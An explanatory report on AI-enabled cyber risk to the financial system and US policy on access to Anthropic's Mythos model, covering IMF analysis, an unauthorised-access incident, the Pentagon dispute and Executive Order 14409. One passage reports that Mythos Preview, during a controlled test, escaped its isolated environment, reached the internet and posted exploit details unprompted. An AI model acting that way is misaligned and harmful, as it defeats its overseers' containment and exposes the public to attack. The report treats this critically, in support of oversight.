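The mixed case and the case with separate causes would look almost the same to a supervisor who examined one bank or an ordinary year, but a mass outage is more than 600 million times as likely in the mixed case. The difference is larger than the table shows, because ten separate outages would probably be spread over the year, while a shared flaw could stop all the banks on the same day.

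The example also makes it less reassuring that, as Elderson observed, no cyberattack has yet set off a wider crisis. If all the risk came from one shared flaw, the chance of going twenty years without an outage would be about two in three, so twenty years without one would be very poor evidence of safety.

The example exaggerates how easily one flaw could stop all twenty banks. This would rarely happen, because banks use different versions of the same software, set it up differently and patch it at different speeds. Attackers would also have to reach every bank before it installed the patch, and the IMF thinks AI would help them do this. AI could raise each bank's 2% risk, but the IMF's staff are mainly concerned that it will raise the part of that risk that the banks share.

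### Which steps have evidence behind them

A fault in widely used software can disrupt many organisations at once, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did by accident in 2024. A case closer to what the IMF fears came in September 2026. *Citrix NetScaler RCE zero-days exploited globally for weeks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers around the world 
spent weeks exploiting two zero-days in Citrix NetScaler, a product that organisations put in front of their networks to manage traffic and remote logins. The attacks are evidence about shared flaws, but not about AI or banks in particular.

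Defenders can also cause a mass outage. Jones (2026) reports in *Citrix urges immediate upgrades of NetScaler amid widespread exploitation attempts* that security teams got urgent calls to disconnect their NetScaler servers before the authorities had confirmed the flaws. In October, central banks were monitoring another global threat, and security agencies told organisations to update immediately or take systems offline (Morina (2026), in *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*). If many banks took systems offline on the same day, customers would lose services even at banks that no attacker had entered.

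In more than 70% of reported cases in 2026, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers used it, according to Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an IMF article from October. They put the share at less than half that in 2021, when makers typically had close to 300 days. The June paper charts a similar trend using data from the website Zero Day Clock, which tracks the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of public disclosure.

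These numbers cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so they do not mean that attackers quickly exploit 70% of all flaws. The figures for 2026 may also look worse now than they will in a few years. If the data group flaws by year of disclosure, a flaw disclosed this spring cannot yet show up as one that attackers took 300 days to exploit. The trend in the June paper's chart also goes back to 2018, long before Mythos, so most of it must have other causes. Even so, attackers probably are exploiting flaws faster. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation now begins within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). That is a different measure, but a week is very little time for a bank that has to test a patch before using it.

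There is less evidence that AI is responsible. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's finding that activity by attackers using AI rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. CrowdStrike also found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others on the network. But Adrian and colleagues note that the vast majority of the attacks CrowdStrike detected involved no malicious software, and that the intruders moved through authorised routes and trusted systems. Patching would do little against someone with a stolen password. Much of the current threat therefore differs from the one in the IMF's main argument, although faster intruders are a problem in both.

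Adrian and colleagues give two examples of outages that disrupted payments. The Bank of England's settlement system had a technical fault in August 2023, and in February 2025 an outage hit TARGET services, which euro area banks use to settle payments and securities trades. Both were technical failures, not attacks, and both affected core financial markets, but neither led to a crisis. They support the step from outage to payment disruption and are slight evidence against the steps that follow.

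The IMF's earlier research is also fairly reassuring about those later steps. In April 2024 its *Global Financial Stability Report* estimated that cyber incidents had caused financial firms about $12 billion in direct losses over the previous two decades. The most extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion. Those figures predate models like Mythos. A loss of $2.5 billion could ruin a small bank, but the largest banks earn far more than that in a year. At that time the IMF had found no significant bank run after a cyberattack, only modest and somewhat persistent withdrawals from smaller American banks.

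A crisis would therefore have to come more from the interruption and the fear it causes than from the direct losses. No cyberattack has yet produced the full sequence of lost confidence, cash shortages and fire sales across many institutions. The IMF's staff infer this sequence from how financial crises with other causes have developed. The inference is reasonable, but the sequence could be interrupted, because customers cannot empty their accounts while a bank's systems are down, and a central bank can lend to sound banks that are short of cash. Adrian and colleagues want central banks to include such lending in their contingency plans for cyberattacks. The lending would help much less if the attackers had damaged the records that show what each bank owns and owes.

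Britain's Financial Conduct Authority received 38 reports of cyber incidents in October 2026, its second-highest monthly total in five years, according to *Cyberattackerna mot banker rusar* (Colliander, 2026). That is consistent with a growing threat, but the IMF's argument depends on incidents having a common cause, and the count does not show whether these did or how serious they were.

### What limits the danger, and for how long

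In May the IMF's staff said two things were limiting the danger: few people had access to AI with advanced cyber abilities, and the financial industry's closed software is harder to attack than open-source code, which anyone can read. They expected both protections to weaken quickly as developers trained more models, the abilities spread and leaks occurred.

They were largely right that access would spread. By the time the June paper came out, OpenAI had announced restricted models that the paper described as broadly similar in capability. Open-weight models have since stayed only months behind the leading closed ones.

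It is harder to judge how much protection closed software gives, and the June paper has evidence on both sides. The paper says that AI is less effective against systems built for a single customer, but also that advanced models can find flaws in old or specialised code, written in programming languages that few human attackers know well, and old banks have a lot of such code. For the twenty banks, though, one-off software has an advantage even if it is no more secure than common software, because a failure takes down one bank and leaves the other nineteen running.

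The staff concluded that "temporary containment is unlikely to substitute for durable defenses". Keeping models like Mythos away from the public only gives defenders more time. The staff did not estimate how much, or argue that Anthropic should have released the model. The delay helps where defenders patch common software, but it does not help with flaws that nobody looks for, or protect banks that do not install the patches.

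Limiting which customers can use a model also gives no protection against the model itself. Adrian and colleagues describe a controlled security test in which Mythos Preview escaped from its isolated environment, reached the public internet and, without being told to, posted details of its exploit on public websites. Anthropic called the publication reckless. Adrian and colleagues cite the episode as one reason governments should not leave the control of frontier models to developers' voluntary rules.

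### What the IMF recommended

The IMF's staff assume that some attacks will succeed, so much of their advice is about what happens after a break-in. They want banks to limit the "blast radius", or the damage one breach can do. A bank can divide its network into sections and make users and programs prove their identity each time they move between sections, so that an intruder who gets into an employee's email cannot reach the payment system. The staff admit that such controls are often costly and complex, but rank them among the most effective against AI-assisted attacks. Banks also need backups and rehearsed plans to restart their most important services quickly. If twenty banks share a flaw, these measures do not make a break-in less likely, but they could limit the damage to office networks and keep all twenty banks operating.

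For supervisors, the most useful proposal is probably a change to stress tests. Tests of whether a bank can restore its computers have usually been separate from tests of whether it has enough capital and cash. Adrian and colleagues want authorities to combine them by simulating a long outage at several banks or at a common supplier and working out the effects on payments, funding and asset prices. This would test the part of the IMF's argument with the least evidence. The simulation would be only as good as its assumptions about how customers and traders behave when frightened, but the authorities would at least have to write those assumptions down.

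The IMF also wants banks to report serious incidents promptly and in a standard form, including which software and suppliers they involve. Because the banks share the same flaws, if the first of the twenty to spot an attack warns the others within an hour, they may still have time to fix the flaw. News of a breach can drive customers away, which gives banks a reason to keep quiet, so a voluntary system would probably miss many incidents.

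Banks may also spend too little on security, because each bank pays the full cost of its defences while other institutions bear part of the damage from an attack on it. Adrian and colleagues use this gap between private and public interest to justify resilience standards that supervisors enforce, closer oversight of the big cloud and AI suppliers, and joint planning with sectors such as energy and telecommunications.

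The paper also recommends that banks defend themselves with AI, since human staff cannot keep up with attacks that run at machine speed. AI tools can spot odd behaviour on a network, isolate infected machines and find flaws in new software before it is installed. The paper warns that these tools need good data and careful management, and can have weaknesses of their own. Its argument also implies a difficulty with this advice, because if most banks buy the same defensive AI, they will share another piece of software. The CrowdStrike outage began with a shared security product.

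Supervisors would need more money and expertise to do all this. Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a standard test of hacking ability, so it can't measure how much better the next model is. Adrian and colleagues worry that officials who rely on such scores, or on developers' own certificates, will underestimate what the models can do.

These recommendations are not binding. The IMF can raise them when it reviews a country's financial system, as it already does with cybersecurity in general, and it can send experts to governments that ask for help.

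### Why poorer countries are more exposed

Banks in poorer countries use much of the same software as those in rich ones, but usually have fewer security staff, less experienced supervisors and little access to the best defensive tools. Adrian and colleagues add that these banks often buy specialised financial programs from small local suppliers, which take longer to patch them. A program loses the advantage of being unique if its supplier serves several banks or the national payment system.

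Patches can add to the danger for a while. Elderson warned euro area banks that each published fix helps attackers target whoever has not installed it. The authors point out that banks in poorer countries may be slow to install fixes that the big software companies send to everyone. The search for flaws in rich countries might therefore make banks in poorer countries less safe in the short term, unless someone helps them keep up.

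An attack on the Central Bank of Lesotho in December 2023 is one example of the kind of disruption the IMF has in mind. It disrupted the national payment system and prevented domestic banks from making transactions. It did not bring down the financial system, and Lesotho is too small for the trouble to have spread far. But the attack shows how much a small country can depend on a single institution's computers.

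Georgieva argued in Brussels that rich countries should help out of self-interest, because the system is connected and "if there is a big weakness, it will be utilized." She added that the world has no international cybersecurity organisation and that one was hard to imagine in the current political climate. That leaves the IMF's own training and technical advice, bilateral aid and whatever the software companies choose to do. Adrian and colleagues suggest concentrating this limited help on the suppliers behind payment systems and other central infrastructure, and using frontier models to search those suppliers' programs for flaws. That is sensible, since one repaired program can protect a whole country's banks, but it requires access to models that were then available mainly to large organisations in a few rich countries.

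Money is the other obstacle. Georgieva told governments to "recognize that patching costs money" and to budget for it. Many poorer countries have little to spare, and a finance minister who spends money on preventing an attack will have no visible result to point to if none comes.

### The October meetings

By its annual meetings in Bangkok in October, the IMF had made cyberattacks one of its three main worries about the financial system, along with a fall in AI-related share prices and a sharp rise in the interest rates that governments pay. The two special chapters of the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026) covered hedge funds and digital "tokens" that represent financial assets. On cyberattacks, Vamvakidis and Wu mainly repeated the call for better incident reporting and resilience testing, and wrote that frontier models could speed up both attack and defence.

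The October report was more careful than Georgieva had been in June about how a crisis would happen. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account of the report (耿 and 刘 (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*), none of the three risks would necessarily threaten financial stability by itself, but they become dangerous if existing weaknesses in the financial system amplify them. On this view, the same attack could cause either a brief disruption or a crisis, depending on how much investors have borrowed and how much cash and capital banks hold at the time.

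The IMF found that those weaknesses were growing. In its test of how the world's banks would cope with a severe economic downturn, banks with 22% of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. Pension funds and insurers hold more assets that are hard to sell quickly and increasingly rely on the same asset managers, so they are more likely to sell at the same time. Governments have high debts and less room to support their economies after a shock. The test did not include a cyberattack, so it does not estimate how likely one is to cause a crisis, but the results suggest that an attack would do more damage now than a year ago.

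Georgieva used the meetings to urge financial leaders to cooperate on debt, AI and cyberattacks, according to 24.ae's *الديون والذكاء الاصطناعي والهجمات الإلكترونية.. صندوق النقد يدق ناقوس الخطر* (2026). In a late November interview with Jeffery (2026), *The IMF’s Tobias Adrian on the rise of new financial stability risks*, Adrian still listed AI among the threats to the financial system's resilience, alongside strained public finances, heavy borrowing by investors and geopolitical conflict.

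## Unauthorised users reach Mythos, and the White House resists wider access

In May, IMF staff said the danger was limited partly because few people had access to models like Mythos. But a small online group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview and had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it. A week after this was reported, it emerged that Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to the model and that the White House opposed the plan. By then the government was using Mythos itself, while the Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic's products were a risk to national security.

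### The incident at a contractor

On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on 7 April and used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group got in through an outside contractor's computing environment, and a contractor's employee seems to have helped. The demonstration is good evidence that the access was real, but not of what the group had done with the model over the previous two weeks.

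Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment.

The available information about the group's conduct comes from Bloomberg's reporting. Its source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The members reportedly described themselves as curious. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they had made no attacks and still had access when Bloomberg published. Nobody has reported any harm, but the main assurance that none occurred comes from an anonymous person who seems to have been close to the group. Records of the group's requests to the model would be better evidence, if Anthropic or the contractor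 kept them.

The investigation was still going on a day after the story broke, and the extent of the access was unclear, according to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Anthropic does not appear to have since published the outcome or said when the group lost its access.

This was unauthorised remote access, and none of the news reports says that anyone took the weights, so Anthropic could still shut the group out once it knew about them. But two weeks is a long time to have access to a model this good at writing exploits. Anthropic's statement also referred to a report rather than to its own monitoring, so journalists may have learned of the group before the company did.

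David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". Thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and Lindner thought each new partner made a leak more likely. He also said that if a random forum could get in, China already had. The only evidence he offered for this was the group's success. A state has far more resources than a forum, so Chinese access is plausible but unproven.

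Anthropic had earlier left details of the unannounced model in a publicly accessible database, where *Fortune* found them. That lapse exposed information about Mythos but did not let anyone use the model.

### The plan for 70 more organisations

About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in late April, and Anthropic proposed expanding that to about 120. The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 April that the White House opposed the plan. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that an administration official, speaking anonymously about private conversations, confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg the same night.

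One reported reason was security. AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, which summarises the Journal, mentions "security concerns" but doesn't specify them. The incident at the contractor, which had become public eight days earlier, is an obvious candidate. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* describes the concern as misuse and says the incident had made officials more anxious about adding users.

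The White House also resisted wider access because officials worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve 70 more organisations without making Mythos less useful to the government agencies that already had it. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive.

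Both reasons come from the Journal's unnamed sources. The official cited by Bloomberg confirmed only that the administration disagreed with the plan, so it is hard to tell which reason counted for more. The difference matters because the two concerns have different remedies. Anthropic could have addressed a security concern by vetting the new users more strictly or monitoring their use more closely. But if the concern was capacity, even a perfectly secure hospital would have had to wait, because its requests would compete with the government's. Making the hospital wait might be defensible if the agencies were repairing something more important than its computers, but officials did not make that argument publicly.

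Anthropic rejected the point about capacity. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in a statement to Axios (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026), adding that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more parties. Neither side gave figures, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in appearing to have enough compute.

The news reports mention no law or order behind the objection. Officials told Anthropic that they disagreed with its plan to relax its own restriction. Kevin Hassett's remarks earlier in the month had suggested that the White House expected a say. Anthropic also had reason to listen because it was trying to repair relations with the administration. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 17 April to discuss Mythos.

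### Would wider access have made anyone safer?

The case for wider access is that more organisations could find and patch their flaws before attackers got a comparable model. By 21 April, Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to identify and patch 271 flaws in Firefox. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, so an organisation that waited for access would have less time to patch its flaws before then.

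The first partners were also not the ones most in need of help. Several were among the world's richest technology companies. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that the largest companies are better equipped than the under-resourced state and local agencies that run some of America's water systems and power distribution.

Anthropic itself supplied the best argument against wider access. It wrote that the bottleneck was now checking flaws, reporting them to the software's maintainers and getting patches installed, rather than finding them. Seventy more organisations searching the same open-source programs could just add to the backlog for the volunteers who maintain them.

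How much this matters depends on who gets access. A company that owns its code can fix it without waiting for anyone, and many of the partners were already using Mythos to write patches. A small water utility that runs other people's software and employs no programmers would probably benefit more if its supplier had the model than if it had the model itself.

Lindner also worried about leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of letting in an outsider. The chance that at least one of *n* organisations does so in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 39% for 50 organisations and 70% for 120. On these numbers, the expansion would have raised the risk a good deal, but the risk was already high with the original group. An intruder with remote access loses it once the developer notices, while any flaw a new partner repairs stays repaired. Expanding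 access is therefore reasonable if Anthropic can spot intruders quickly, though the April incident casts doubt on that.

### What happened to the plan

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations, more than twice the number in the plan the White House had opposed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200. On the illustrative figures above, the chance of a leak within a year would be 87%.

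The newcomers came from more than 15 countries and from industries that the first group had barely covered, including power, water and healthcare. Many were suppliers whose software other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it got access, which partly addressed the security objection.

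The announcement credited "several weeks of close collaboration" with partners, the security industry and the US government, among others. It did not mention the objection, computing capacity or the plan for 70 organisations. Officials had presumably agreed to the larger expansion or stopped resisting it, but neither side has explained what changed. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include the original 70.

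The objection therefore seems to have delayed wider access by about five weeks at most. It was an early case of the government helping to decide who may use a frontier model. By late June, OpenAI was offering a preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, according to Fortune (2026).

### A supply chain risk that the NSA was using

The Pentagon had turned against Anthropic before Mythos appeared. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and in early 2026 they were renegotiating it. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

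When the talks broke down in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a supply chain risk and President Trump told the government to stop using its technology. The formal designation, which followed in March, restricted the military's use of Claude and barred defence contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. The government usually reserves this label for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

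One statute the department invoked defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" national security systems. Senator Mark Kelly read these words to Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, at an Armed Services Committee hearing, in an exchange that Kelly's office published. Kelly contrasted them with Michael's explanation on a podcast in March, which Michael had begun by asking what would happen if the software "went down". A supplier that might fail or refuse a job is a real problem for an army, but that risk is different from sabotage by an adversary.

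The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was meanwhile using Mythos Preview, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop* (19 April). One of them said that other parts of the department were using it too. The sources did not know how the NSA was using the model. Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) could not immediately verify the claim, but later reporting supports it. In June, two people familiar with the matter said that parts of the agency had lost access to the newer Mythos 5 because of the export control order, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

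Civilian agencies got access unevenly. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services, did not have Mythos when the NSA did, according to a second Axios report also titled *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency got full access only around 10 June and still had no clear guidance from the White House on using the model. For about two months, CISA had less access to the model than some of the companies it advises.

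By mid-April the White House was negotiating with Anthropic over the use of Mythos in federal agencies, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). At the end of the month, while the White House was resisting the plan for 70 organisations, its staff were drafting an action that would let agencies work around the Pentagon's designation. Hegseth remained hostile to Anthropic, telling Congress on 30 April that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company.

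Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that this is what happens when the government regulates by contract. One agency's failed negotiation becomes policy for everyone, and other agencies then look for exemptions.

The two positions are partly compatible. A military that builds Claude into its operations depends on Anthropic to keep supplying it on acceptable terms, whereas an agency that uses Mythos to look for flaws in its own networks can stop at any time and keep the results. The NSA's use was therefore fairly harmless if the Pentagon was worried about dependence. The statute's wording suggests the worry was sabotage, but the NSA's use makes that hard to believe, because a government that feared sabotage should have been especially unwilling to show Anthropic's model the weak points of sensitive networks.

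The two courts in which Anthropic sued have split. It filed in both because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in northern California ruled that one of these was "unlawful retaliation" and did not think that Anthropic's products posed a meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

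On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the department had sufficient grounds to treat continued integration of Claude into its systems as a risk covered by the law. That reasoning is closer to a worry about dependence than about sabotage. CCIA, a technology trade association, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that it widens what can count as a supply chain risk and makes contractors less certain of their position. Anthropic said it disagreed with the court and was considering a further appeal.

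### Warner's statement about classified systems

The most alarming public claim about Mythos came from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In March he led five other senators in questioning six AI companies about their dealings with the Pentagon, according to his office's *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements* (2026). He later responded to Project Glasswing by urging industry to patch faster.

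On 11 June, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Warner argued that developers should have to submit their most advanced models for testing before release. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and did so "not in weeks but in hours". He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, one from an industry association and three from research institutes, and none of them was in a position to confirm or correct the claim.

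The remark got little attention until *The Economist* quoted it. Social media users then misreported it as the NSA confirming a breach. The work was actually a red-team exercise, in which authorised testers attack an organisation's systems to find weak points. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that he thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions" and regretted leaving out such caveats. Joshi later wrote that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd.

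An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a narrower account on 23 June, in a story that SecurityWeek ran as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, and that it had found some vulnerabilities within hours. That did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

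The two accounts differ greatly, because someone who has found a flaw still needs an exploit and a way to reach the machine. Governments normally keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so an outsider would first have to get onto the network, which authorised testers may not have needed to do. It is also unclear how many systems the exercise covered, how serious the flaws were and how much of the work the human testers did.

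The official's version is more believable than Warner's, because it fits what other tests of Mythos found and Warner was repeating a conversation from memory. But the official is anonymous and may be the same person who spoke to Joshi, and the government had an obvious interest in playing down weaknesses in its most secret networks. Judging by the news coverage, Rudd has not publicly said what he told Warner.

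IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), from a company that advises corporate security teams, took the episode as a sign that AI can speed up the search for flaws in old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernise. Its experts recommended dividing networks into isolated sections and improving detection now, while planning upgrades that will take longer.

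By November, Warner was the incoming chairman of the Intelligence Committee and wanted a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities, according to Walsh (2026), in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors*. But when a series of network outages that month led to speculation about rogue AI or foreign attackers, he said he did not believe either was responsible.

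## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished review framework

When the White House objected in April to Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations access to its model, officials cited no law or written procedure. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which outlined a procedure for future models. Under the order, a developer can let the government examine a model with strong hacking abilities before any other outsider uses it, then choose the next users together with officials. The order left the details to a framework, which officials finished two months later. They showed it to a small group of companies but have not published it.

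### Testing agreements and a postponed order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was already testing frontier models by agreement with their developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

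By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure the abilities someone would gain by stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Any changes a developer makes after testing are voluntary.

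The CAISI agreements were a sharp change for an administration that had put speed ahead of guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Some officials wanted to go further. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the White House was discussing Pentagon-led safety tests for models used by federal, state and local governments.

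Officials reportedly considered making reviews mandatory. An early outline of the order would have given the government 90 days to assess each model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it that day. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* quotes him as disliking "certain aspects of it" and not wanting to hinder America's lead over China. Companies had also complained of overregulation. The version he signed twelve days later made review voluntary and cut the assessment period to 30 days.

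Thirty days is probably enough to measure what a model can do, since AISI and Anthropic's staff learned a great deal about Mythos Preview within weeks, but it is much less useful for repairing software. The original 90 days would have matched the usual deadline for fixing a reported flaw, so many software makers could have patched what the government found before anyone else had the model.

### Defending systems and prosecuting hackers

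Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defence. It gave the Pentagon and the committee that oversees the most sensitive government networks 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of their systems. CISA had the same deadline to issue binding directives for civilian agencies.

The agency also has to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". Project Glasswing had mostly left out such organisations at first. Five weeks after the White House resisted wider access to Mythos, the president was telling an agency to arrange it for some of the organisations least able to defend themselves.

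The order came with little new money. It directs officials to look for existing grants and to hire more security specialists through the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme that had taken on only ten people by early June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it is unclear how agencies will pay for the tools they are supposed to offer states and towns.

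The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. It is meant to coordinate the search so that companies do not all scan the same programs. It is also meant to confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. The later steps are the bottleneck Anthropic had described, so the clearinghouse is at least aimed at the right problem.

Finally, the attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, or to commit other crimes during a break-in. The order creates no new offence and relies on existing laws against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Prosecution may deter criminals whom American police can arrest but will do little about hackers working for a hostile government.

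Trump cited only his general authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". A president can use that authority to direct federal agencies but generally needs a specific statute to impose new duties on private companies. This is one reason the parts of the order that concern AI developers are voluntary.

### Thirty days before what?

The order's central term, "covered frontier model", means a model whose cyber abilities pass a certain threshold. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests and set the threshold. The NSA director decides whether a particular model passes it, after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA.

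Agencies had the same 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Developers can use it to ask whether a model counts as covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to select trusted partners.

Under the order, the government gets a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". The 30 days are a maximum, so a review could take a week. Public release comes after the partners' stage, and the order does not limit how long that stage can last. News reports often describe the early access instead as lasting 30 days before public release, as *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) does, and Washington Technology calls it "pre-public access".

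The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model, but the order leaves intact the powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to restrict access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### How one model would go through the process

Suppose a company finishes a model called Heron on 1 September and takes part in every stage of the review. The dates are invented, but the order of events follows the text.

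| Date | What happens | Who decides | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The company asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model | The company, voluntarily | The threshold |
| September | The government tests Heron and classes it as covered | The NSA director | The tests and the threshold |
| 1–30 October | Only the government has early access | The company, voluntarily | The detailed terms of access |
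| October | The company and officials select trusted partners | Both, if the company takes part | The criteria and the names |
| 31 October | Trusted partners start using Heron | The company | Which organisations have it |
| 1 December | The public gets Heron | The company, with no licence needed | Any changes officials asked for |

In this example, the government gets Heron 61 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, the government would get the model on 1 November, a day after the outside partners, and officials would have no time to examine it first.

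The company can decline to take part or leave the process at any point. The Congressional Research Service lists companies declining to take part among the scheme's possible gaps, along with a threshold that covers too few models and a review too short to find the dangers. Even a willing company has difficulty planning, because it may not learn where the threshold is until late in development. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

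The order does not let the testers stop Heron's release, even if they find that the model can break into well-defended networks. They can only ask the company to wait or to strengthen the safeguards. Since June, though, developers have known that the government might use export controls if a company refuses, which puts pressure on them to comply even though the requests are voluntary.

It is also unclear what the government may do with Heron during its 30 days. The NSA defends American networks and spies on foreign ones, and a model that writes exploits would be useful for both. The order makes access subject to "appropriate" rules on use, but those rules are in the unpublished framework. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so officials want to use such models as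 well as test them.

### OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in stages

OpenAI went through a similar process before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 after it had been showing the model to the government for about a month. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

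On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company, a stricter process than OpenAI had expected. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending networks.

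OpenAI called its restrictions voluntary, unlike those on Anthropic, according to Fortune. They were voluntary in the sense that OpenAI received no order. But the government had forced Anthropic to take two models offline two weeks earlier, and OpenAI presumably had that in mind when it agreed.

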